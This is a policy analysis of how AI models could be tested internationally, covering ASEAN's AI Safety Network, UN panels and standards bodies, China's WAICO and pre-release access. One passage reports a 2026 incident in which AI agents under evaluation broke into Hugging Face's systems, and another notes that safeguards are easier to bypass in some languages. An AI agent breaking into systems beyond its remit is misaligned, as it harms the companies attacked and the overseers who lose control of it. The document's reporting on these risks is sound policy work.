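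Countries can't divide up the engineering so easily. Somebody has to write the tests, run the software, keep the results secure and interpret the failures. One cyber range like Zero Energy could serve 11 countries. If each built its own, they would pay for the same work 11 times and compete for the same few specialists.

The members could also gain influence by acting together. KRI argues that a bloc of 700 million people would have a better chance in negotiations with powerful states and large technology companies. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*, which the members' digital ministers adopted in January, likewise aims to strengthen the region's "collective voice" in global AI governance.

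A shared institute could help Asian countries influence AI standards. On the ISO and IEC committee for AI, each participating country has one vote on a draft. ASEAN members that agreed on a position beforehand could cast several votes for it, but only if they had joined the committee and sent people who could follow the technical argument. A regional institute would have no vote, but it could give the smaller delegations test results and a draft position, which few of them could produce alone.

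So far Singapore has been willing to act without its neighbours. At the United Nations in September 2026, its foreign minister called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

Supporters also want the region to depend less on Washington and Beijing. Nachiappan says Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Amazon are expanding their investments in the region, while Huawei and Alibaba dominate telecommunications and digital platforms. Governments want money and computing power from both sides without relying on either. They have good reason to be wary when one side assesses the other's models, as CAISI does with Chinese ones.

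An institute that ran the same tests on American and Chinese models would give Southeast Asian governments a second opinion. It would do little to reduce their dependence on foreign models, because a ministry that distrusted both countries' models would still need to use one. Japan presents the ASEAN-Japan AI Co-Creation Initiative partly as an answer to that problem. Fulcrum, a Singaporean commentary site, describes it as a plan to develop local talent and resilience instead of relying on foreign models. That would take much longer and cost far more than setting up a test laboratory.

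### ASEAN AI Safe

Malaysia made the ASEAN AI Safety Network one of its main economic projects when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. The members' digital ministers backed the idea in Bangkok that January. Malaysia then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that hosted the work.

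On 26 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration establishing the AI Safety Network. The text opens with the members' shared interest in benefiting from AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, participation is voluntary and non-binding, and the network respects national sovereignty while encouraging members to follow regional principles and international standards. The governments named misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and their own uneven technical capacity as concerns.

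The network is supposed to support two existing ASEAN bodies, a meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. MyDIGITAL describes the network's job as building the region's skills, encouraging research and helping members adopt AI safely. It would work with foreign governments, international organisations, companies and universities. MyDIGITAL doesn't list testing models among the network's functions, and a voluntary network can't make a company hand over a model.

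The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) described plans for a secretariat in Malaysia to run the network's daily operations and a governing council of senior officials to set its direction. Malaysia was to present the institutional arrangements to ASEAN's digital ministers in January 2026 and open the headquarters soon afterwards.

The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said afterwards that they had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). VietnamPlus's report of the same remarks, *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*, adds that the network would help members prepare regulation and safeguards.

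The ministers' Hanoi declaration mentions ASEAN AI Safe only once, as an example of the mechanisms that support the working group on AI governance. The working group, which Chua and colleagues say Singapore leads, remains in charge. Malaysia would therefore host the network's staff, while Singapore led the working group they were meant to support. The same paragraph of the declaration covers sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, looking for practical uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes (controlled trials of new products).

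The launch of ASEAN's AI safety network has been delayed. In August 2025, The Sun (2025) reported that the first stage would begin by early 2026. On 18 July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told a meeting in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" and called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The year's last ASEAN summit ended on 17 November, and ASEAN appears not to have announced a launch by early December.

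ASEAN doesn't appear to have published a budget or staffing plan for ASEAN AI Safe. As host, Malaysia will presumably provide an office and some of the staff. ASEAN's central secretariat is funded by equal contributions from its members, which keeps its budget close to what the poorest can afford. If members funded ASEAN AI Safe the same way, it could pay for meetings and training, but probably not for engineers and a cyber range.

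### Would it work?

The proposed network may duplicate existing work, because its secretariat could easily end up producing more guides. Singapore already has an AI safety institute and belongs to the international network of such institutes, and ASEAN has published a guide to AI governance, an expanded guide for generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI.

Supporters can answer that the existing testers don't have to act on the concerns of countries outside their own. Singapore's institute has no duty to test a model that worries Laos, and Laos has no seat in the international Network. This is a good argument if the new body would run tests or provide another service that its members can't get elsewhere. It is much weaker for the functions ASEAN has described, because ASEAN's working group could organise training and exchanges of good practice without a new network.

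Differences in capacity are another difficulty. KRI contrasts Singapore, which regularly leads rankings of governments' readiness for AI, with Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, which are still working on basic internet connections. Chua and colleagues say the region's diversity has both benefits and drawbacks. Pooling resources helps countries that couldn't afford their own laboratory, but those countries also have few engineers to send to a shared one, so Singaporeans might do most of the work and choose most of the subjects.

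Khoo also had doubts about Malaysia. Its National AI Office was new, and Khoo thought it needed to establish its own rules and expertise before it could lead others. KRI was more confident, citing Malaysia's national guidelines and its recent investment in AI infrastructure, talent and research. The delay since January 2026 fits Khoo's caution better, but the project needs the agreement of 11 governments, so the delay may not be Malaysia's fault.

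ASEAN normally makes decisions by consensus, so one member can hold up a common position. If an institute run this way found a serious weakness in a Chinese or American model whose developer was about to build a data centre in a member country, that member would have a reason to delay the report or remove the company's name. An institute that needed every government's approval for each publication would probably publish mostly uncontroversial results.

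The members could avoid this by negotiating rules before the institute produces its first embarrassing result. They might let the director publish results without their permission, or let willing countries begin while the others waited. ASEAN's charter already allows such flexible participation in economic commitments under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, although the members must first agree by consensus to use it. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* also lists the network as voluntary, so a country that dislikes a project can presumably stay out of it.

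Khoo cites ASEAN's human rights commission as an example of successful cooperation, crediting it with bringing governments' and civil society's views together. The commission also works by consensus and has no mandate to investigate individual complaints. It is a reasonable model for consultation, but a poor one for a body that may have to criticise a powerful company.

Southeast Asia also has almost no frontier developers. Nachiappan reports that fewer than ten laboratories produce over 80% of frontier models. A regional institute would have no local company like OpenAI to visit, and no government in the region could threaten such a company with domestic law. The institute's supporters would have to rely on the size of the market and on developers' wish to know about faults in their products.

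This matters less for open-weight models. An ASEAN institute could have tested DeepSeek's or Z.ai's at any time. Those models may be more relevant to the region than the newest American one, since local companies can build cheap services on them. The institute could also test the finished services, as Singapore's accredited private testers will. It would still need the developers' cooperation to warn of dangers in closed models before their release.

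An institute for all of Asia would solve part of this problem, because China has several of the leading developers. But China would have to share a laboratory with Japan and India, and political trust among the three is low. A Japanese official might want to search a Chinese model for back doors, while Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome Japanese staff with close links to American intelligence agencies. India would want the institute to cover its own languages and priorities.

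ASEAN currently deals with China, Japan and India separately. On 16 November 2026, during the summit week in Manila, Malaysia called for closer ASEAN cooperation with China on AI governance and regulatory safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). The next day, Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security (EconoTimes, *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit*, 2026), and India and ASEAN committed to using AI responsibly for disaster warnings and response (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*, 2026).

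All three are willing to talk to ASEAN about AI, but none of these agreements brings them together. Kao told the Shanghai meeting that ASEAN and China could coordinate more closely on standards, training and safety norms. Japan instead starts from the code of conduct that came out of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which China did not help write. ASEAN could probably continue both sets of talks for years, but getting China and Japan to agree on one set of tests would be harder.

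China and Japan already share a technical institution with Southeast Asia. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office in Singapore monitors the economies of ASEAN members, China, Japan and South Korea, and publishes its assessments. India is not a member. The office grew out of the 1997 Asian financial crisis, which gave all of its members a strong reason to want early warning of the next one. But it works mainly with economic data and meetings with officials, which are much less sensitive than details of how to break into a network. A similar office could plausibly study fraud, accidents and the quality of safeguards in Asian languages, but it would have trouble with national security tests.

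### Three possible designs

The choice of design depends on what members want tested. Suppose a company publishes a new open-weight model and banks in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam begin to use it for customer service. The three governments would want to know whether it helps fraudsters, whether its safeguards work in local languages and whether it contains a back door.

With a shared laboratory, a single team would download the model, run all the tests and report to every member. It would keep its specialists together, learn from each test and apply the same method throughout. It would still need native speakers to mark the answers, but could hire them or borrow them from the members. The disadvantage is that before any testing started, the members would have to choose a host, agree on a budget and salaries high enough to attract engineers, and decide who could see an alarming result.

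In a network with shared tests, a central office would choose the prompts and software settings, and a university or agency in each country would test the model in that country's language. The central office would then combine the results. ASEAN has experience dividing technical work this way. Its food reference laboratories are in different member states and specialise in different hazards.

A network would be cheap to start and could include local experts from the beginning. It would also need strict instructions, because small differences in method had a large effect on the international Network's first joint exercise. If the Thai team allowed a model five attempts and the Indonesian team allowed one, the difference between their scores might have nothing to do with language. Long tests of agents would be especially difficult to divide among teams, because a team has to watch the whole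 attempt to understand where it went wrong.

A lead country could start sooner than either. Its own institute would test the model and share the findings with its neighbours, perhaps training their staff at the same time. Singapore and Japan are the obvious candidates. Singapore's institute has experience of multilingual tests, and the country became ASEAN's incoming chair for 2027 on 17 November (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026). The plans it had described by then were mostly about using AI. Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) mentions shared AI tools and help for small firms.

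Japan has made the clearer offer. *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the ministers adopted a joint statement on safe and trustworthy AI on 15 January. In it, they promised to take account of local languages and cultures and to respect ASEAN's independence. The summary in the ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* includes cooperation with "AISI", almost certainly meaning J-AISI. But J-AISI is still trying to build the capacity to test frontier models for Japan, so it could not yet provide that service to 11 other countries.

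The smaller countries would get results quickly from a lead country but would have little control over them. Japan might prioritize risks that affect Japanese companies, and Singapore might hesitate to publish something that upset an important investor. A written agreement could guarantee every member the full results and the right to request a certain number of tests each year. Without one, the region would replace some of its dependence on Washington and Beijing with dependence on Tokyo or Singapore.

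| | One laboratory | Network with shared tests | Lead country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs the tests** | A permanent regional team | Agencies and universities in each country | The lead country's institute |
| **Best suited to** | Long agent tests, cyber ranges, back doors | Safeguards, bias and fraud in many languages | An early start, and training for neighbours |
| **Main weakness** | Members must agree on money, host and secrecy first | Differences in method can spoil comparisons | The lead country chooses what to test and share |
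| **Nearest existing example** | ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, for economic monitoring | ASEAN's food reference laboratories | Japan's offer of cooperation through J-AISI |

A network with shared tests looks like the best choice for languages and fraud. Local knowledge is most useful in these areas, each country can afford its share of the marking, and testers can start immediately on open-weight models. ASEAN AI Safe could coordinate this from Kuala Lumpur without new legal powers if its members gave it a few engineers as well as officials.

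Testing AI models for hacking and weapons capabilities requires a permanent team, expensive facilities and a government that can protect secrets. A lead country could provide these sooner than 11 governments could agree on a shared laboratory. The laboratory would become attractive if members later found they couldn't rely on the lead country to test for the risks that worry them or to share its results.

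## The case for an independent standards body linked to the United Nations

The international Network covers 35 countries, and ASEAN AI Safe would cover 11. Supporters of a body linked to the United Nations want one that all 193 UN members could join. They often call it a standards body, although many want it to do much more than write standards.

Proposals for a UN-linked standards body tend to merge four jobs. For a model's ability to break into computer networks, for example, assessing the science means reviewing the research and telling governments how fast that ability is growing. Writing standards means agreeing on a specification, such as how many attempts a model gets in a hacking test and what the tester must report. Certifying means checking a company or product against the specification and issuing a certificate. Inspecting means sending officials into a laboratory or data centre,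 with a legal right to enter, to find out whether a company or government has told the truth.

A new body could realistically assess the science yet have no hope of carrying out inspections. A scientific panel can work with a few dozen experts and published papers, but inspectors need a treaty and access to the information that companies and governments guard most closely.

### What a link to the UN would mean in law

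The UN General Assembly can create a body by resolution, under Article 22 of the UN Charter. This is quick because governments don't have to ratify anything. But the Assembly can change the body's mandate or close it, and it can't give the body power over companies.

A UN specialised agency, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has its own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement that ties it to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has its own treaty, and it reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a much looser link, as a private association of national standards bodies that cooperates with UN agencies but answers to none of them.

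Only a treaty could give international inspectors a general right of entry, and only in the countries that ratified it. A body created by resolution would have to rely on invitations.

### What the UN's advisers recommended

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. That October he set up an advisory body of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its terms of reference included making recommendations on a new agency.

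*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, advised against creating an international AI agency for the time being. The advisers concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

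The advisers wanted the UN to collect and review technical standards written by other bodies rather than write its own. The ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, and ISO with its electrical counterpart IEC had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018. The advisers complained that these standards didn't fit together, since terms as basic as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions. They proposed a standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, debate their quality and look for gaps.

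The exchange has partly come about. The first part of the ITU's report on its 2025 AI summit covers an International AI Standards Exchange, and ISO, IEC and the ITU held a joint standards summit in Seoul that December.

The advisers did list developments that might justify an agency later. These included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state. The agency might then write safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that countries were meeting their obligations. It could check countries against any safety standards that existed by then.

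### What the General Assembly created

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly acted on two of the advisers' seven recommendations, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), places both "within the United Nations" and excludes military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution limits the panel to analysing existing research, so it doesn't test models. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days. The advisers had wanted two meetings a year and a place where governments could report serious AI incidents, but the resolution includes neither. The resolution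 also doesn't assign anyone to write standards, certify or inspect.

In February 2026, the United States, which objects to global governance of AI, voted against appointing the panel's members. The United Nations record shows that 117 countries voted in favour, only Paraguay and the United States voted against, and two countries abstained.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and had published a preliminary report by 1 July. It found that methods for evaluating AI were underdeveloped, that the institutions needed for independent assessment were "embryonic", and that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. These findings support building more testing capacity somewhere. But the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies,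 saying that this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing and meeting summary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel also raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns the joint security of states, and not just how companies run themselves.

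The advisers listed the prospect of uncontrollable systems as one of their conditions for considering an agency. The evidence for that prospect is stronger than it was in 2024, although the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Governments therefore have a good reason to reconsider an agency, even if they reach the same conclusion.

A further brief from November, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. It reports that safety protections can be easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. Countries can check this for themselves using test questions written with native speakers, which supports the argument for local testing in Asia.

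The dialogue has produced less. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Governments and other groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most others put safety first. A UN body that followed its members' wishes might therefore spend more time on training and computing power than on testing frontier models.

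The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. It contains no standard or procedure for incidents. The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may matter more, because its co-chairs have to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

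### Proposals for an international AI agency

Academic proposals go further than the UN has. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues including Bengio, describes four separate bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to AI, and a fourth would do safety research.

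*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and check whether each government met them. Members could then refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries. The organisation wouldn't need to examine every model, and the trade restrictions would penalise countries that stayed out. But the restrictions depend on the largest economies agreeing to impose them, including on one another.

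In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems, with authority to inspect them, require audits and restrict their deployment. OpenAI's more recent proposal is much more modest, calling for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead.

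The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) offers a proposal closer to the current UN process. It recommends one framework agreement with annexes that governments could negotiate separately, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Singapore made a broadly similar suggestion at the UN in September 2026, although its foreign minister left open whether common testing standards would need a new institution.

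### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) and the Chinese state news agency between them name ten of the founders: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Indonesia and Laos belong to ASEAN, and none of the ten is in the international Network.

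Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not a UN body. Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. His attendance gave WAICO some prestige but no legal connection to the UN.

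Xinhua counts all 29 signatories as founding members, though treaties like this normally take effect only after enough countries ratify them. WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. That could eventually include any of the four jobs, but WAICO does not appear to have published a standard or a test so far. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it has no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

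That judgement came within days of the signing and may prove too harsh. Many developing countries want training and computing power, which China is offering. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. Members that rely on Chinese models and training might later adopt Chinese testing methods too, even if WAICO never issues a formal standard.

| Proposal or body | Assess the science | Write standards | Certify | Inspect |
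|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body (2024) | Yes, through a panel | No; register and discuss those of others | No | Only if a later agency proves necessary |
| General Assembly resolution (2025) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Yes, through a commission | Yes, through a separate organisation | Not a main function | Possibly, as monitoring |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Not a main function | Yes, for government oversight | Yes, of countries | Checks on governments, not on each model |
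| OpenAI's leaders (2023) | Not a main function | Implied | Yes, through tests of compliance | Yes |
| NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026) | Yes | A common evaluation framework | Not specified | Not specified |
| WAICO (2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who writes AI standards now

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Each country has one national member. Britain's is BSI and America's is ANSI, both private non-profits, while China's is a government agency. These bodies send experts, many of whom work for technology companies. Around 40 countries participate fully in SC 42, including China and the United States.

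A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. If 40 participating countries vote and nobody else does, a draft with 27 votes in favour and 13 against has the two-thirds majority but fails, because 13 is more than a quarter of 40. It needs 30 votes in favour, so no single country can block it, but any 11 can by voting against it together.

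The ITU works differently because it belongs to the UN system and its full members are governments. Companies and universities can pay to join its study groups, where they propose and draft texts. The ITU can approve a routine technical text about two months after a study group decides it is ready. If a text affects regulation or policy, governments are consulted for longer and make the final decision, and a single government can block approval by opposing the text at the final meeting. An ITU standard on dangerous capabilities would probably take this slower route.

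The ITU is already interested in testing. One of its study groups works on AI benchmarks, and Tanner and colleagues report that the group's work was the basis for a workshop at the ITU's July 2026 summit. A Chinese government research academy also launched an initiative there to pool testing resources internationally. A new UN-linked body would therefore start with a competitor inside the UN system.

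### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to publication

The best-known AI standard so far is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its development or use of AI. SC 42's members approved the project in 2020. Approval requires a two-thirds majority and a promise from several countries to supply experts, so that a committee doesn't start work without people to do it.

A working group then wrote drafts and sent them to the participating countries, whose experts replied with written comments. The group had to answer each comment by changing the text or explaining why it wouldn't. In 2022 the committee sent a fuller draft to every national member of ISO and IEC for the main ballot, which lasts 12 weeks. After more revisions and a final vote, ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The process took more than three years, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

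Private auditors, not ISO or IEC, certify companies, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. The standard for how auditors assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certification.

The certificate also shows only that an auditor found the required policies, risk assessments and lines of responsibility in place. A company could meet every requirement and still release a model that is very good at hacking, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Setting such limits would require a separate standard, which would be much harder to agree on.

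### Nuclear inspectors, climate scientists and aircraft

Supporters of an inspection agency usually start with the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. The inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take samples. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss would matter.

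This works because the material is scarce, physical and necessary for a weapon. Countries also get something in return, since the IAEA helps them use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. The United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, also both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

AI has no equivalent of plutonium, though advanced chips come closest because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and few companies can make them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they couldn't work out from the count what a model could do, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it as a file. *Governing AI for Humanity* makes a similar point that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, but weapons that use AI need not be either.

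The nuclear bargain also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from the full inspections that apply to everyone else. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a better match for scientific assessment. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 to review published research. Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings later. The IPCC has also been able to draw on a large public literature about a physical system whose basic laws don't change between reports.

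AI researchers have less evidence to work with than climate scientists, because developers keep much of it private and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of reports, which allows much more thorough review than the AI panel's annual schedule. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The AI panel also publishes without governments' line-by-line approval, which makes it faster and more independent but makes its conclusions easier for governments to ignore.

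The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the most useful model for standards. Its council of elected member states adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, usually after about two years' work. A standard takes effect unless a majority of members object, and a country that can't comply has to tell the others how its rules differ. ICAO audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. The main pressure to comply comes from governments, which can restrict flights from countries with poor oversight.

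Aviation had several advantages. Countries need one another's permission to land, aircraft designs change slowly, and crashes are public events that independent investigators examine. Nearly every country also has an aviation authority for ICAO to audit. Few have an equivalent for frontier AI, and a government can't easily block a model that people download or reach over the internet. A government could refuse to buy an uncertified model for its own departments, or forbid banks and hospitals from using one. That would put some pressure on companies, but wouldn't stop a criminal from using an open-weight model.

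The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that international standards can succeed without coming from the UN. It has no treaty, but its members review one another's laws, and countries with bad reviews find it harder to do business with foreign banks. About 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its rules. Supporters of the international Network would like to follow the same path, with a small group writing the standards first and most of the world joining later.

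### Membership, independence and a single set of rules

The best argument for a UN link is that it would include countries that now have no say. The UN's advisers looked at seven important AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. People in those countries use the same models as everyone else, but their governments have less reason to accept a British or Chinese test as a global standard if they had no part in choosing it.

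A right to attend isn't enough to give poorer countries a part in writing standards. ISO has about 170 members, but only about a quarter of them participate fully in its AI committee. Following the development of a technical standard for three years takes specialists, time and travel money. A universal body would need to pay for poorer countries' experts, or the same few delegations would do most of the writing.

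Supporters also want the body to be independent of the companies it judges. Lack of independence is a serious weakness of the present system, since developers' employees help write ISO standards and AISI works out good practice with developers. But a connection to the UN doesn't guarantee independence. In July 2026 the ITU's secretary-general helped launch an AI commission whose members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and senior figures from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition, a technology they were selling.

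The scientific panel has stricter rules, including disclosure of members' financial and professional interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that it hasn't explained how it secures its independence. Governments can also put pressure on such a body. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel during the negotiations over it. Wherever it was based, a standards body would need fixed terms for its staff, published votes and a ban on taking money from developers.

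A single set of rules would save companies from repeating similar tests for every country. Even a voluntary standard could enter national law without a new treaty, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But ISO, IEC and ITU standards can already have this effect, so the argument supports a good international standard more than a new organisation.

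Common rules might also be only as strict as the least willing country would accept. Countries would agree more easily on methods. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization said at the Geneva dialogue that national approaches could work together without a single model of governance.

### Slowness, vetoes, staff and duplication

Standards bodies have been slow to produce AI standards. Besides the three years for ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 took about four years from its first meeting to publish a standard on AI terminology. Work has also been slow in Europe, even though the EU's AI Act relies on standards. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and Europe's standards bodies approved the first around the summer of 2026. By then the EU had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't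 ready.

A UN body could avoid some of this delay by standardising the parts of testing that change slowly. For example, testers will still need to record a model's version, tools and number of attempts after today's hacking tests have become useless. Governments could agree on those requirements in a main text and let experts update the tests in annexes, much as the NYU proposal suggests. This would help only if governments did not renegotiate each annex.

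The objection about vetoes applies mainly to an agency that would rely on the Security Council to punish violations. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so such an agency could do little against the United States or China. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which appointed the panel despite American opposition. The United States and China could also refuse to ratify a treaty. A standards body could still write useful standards without them, and companies might follow those standards to sell in other markets, but the body couldn't inspect laboratories in those two countries.

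The new body would have trouble getting technical staff from the start. The General Assembly told the UN secretariat to support the panel and dialogue within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. This funding may be enough to produce reports, but not to employ a team that can build a cyber range. Supporters can point out that ISO and ICAO borrow most of their experts, but many of the best AI experts work for developers, and borrowing them would weaken the independence meant to justify the new body. Borrowing from national institutes would be safer, but the richest countries would supply most of the experts.

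If the new body would only write standards, the hardest objection to answer is that it would duplicate the work of existing organisations. ISO and IEC already have procedures for writing standards, the ITU is already linked to the UN, and China and the United States are members of all three. Participants in the Brookings discussion were also wary of new frameworks, and one thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate organisations that already exist.

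The clearest gap is in oversight of the national institutes themselves. A UN-linked body could audit them as ICAO audits aviation authorities, looking at their staff, their records, how they handle failed tests and whether a minister can suppress a result. The auditors wouldn't need a copy of any model or the questions in a weapons test. The audits would give a government with no institute, such as Laos, some basis for deciding whose findings to use. AISI might welcome an audit, but CAISI would probably refuse one under the present administration. Even a willing institute would have to keep the auditors out of its classified work.

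## Whether an institute outside the United States can get models before release

A body can audit a national institute's work without access to any models, but it needs access to test them. For the most capable closed models, it must ask one of a few companies, most of them American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described advanced AI development as concentrated in a few firms in the United States and China, and considered it unclear whether Britain would have access to what they built. Chinese firms publish the parameters of many of their best models, so the debate over early access mostly concerns American ones.

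Until September 2026, Britain had better access than any other foreign government. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI could test almost every Western frontier model before deployment, and that only the United States could do the same (Sandle, 3 August). AISI had no legal right to this access, and within a month Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI first. A new institute in Kuala Lumpur or Geneva would start without AISI's staff, record or contacts, so it would be unlikely to get better access.

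Early access can give testers more than brief use of a finished model. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers their models in 2025, along with documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic also let them work on systems at several stages of development and changed its defences in response to their findings. Testers can find the same faults after release, but attackers will also have access to the model by then.

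### Executive Order 14409

The US government made its own claim to early access in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

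The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is likely to be covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

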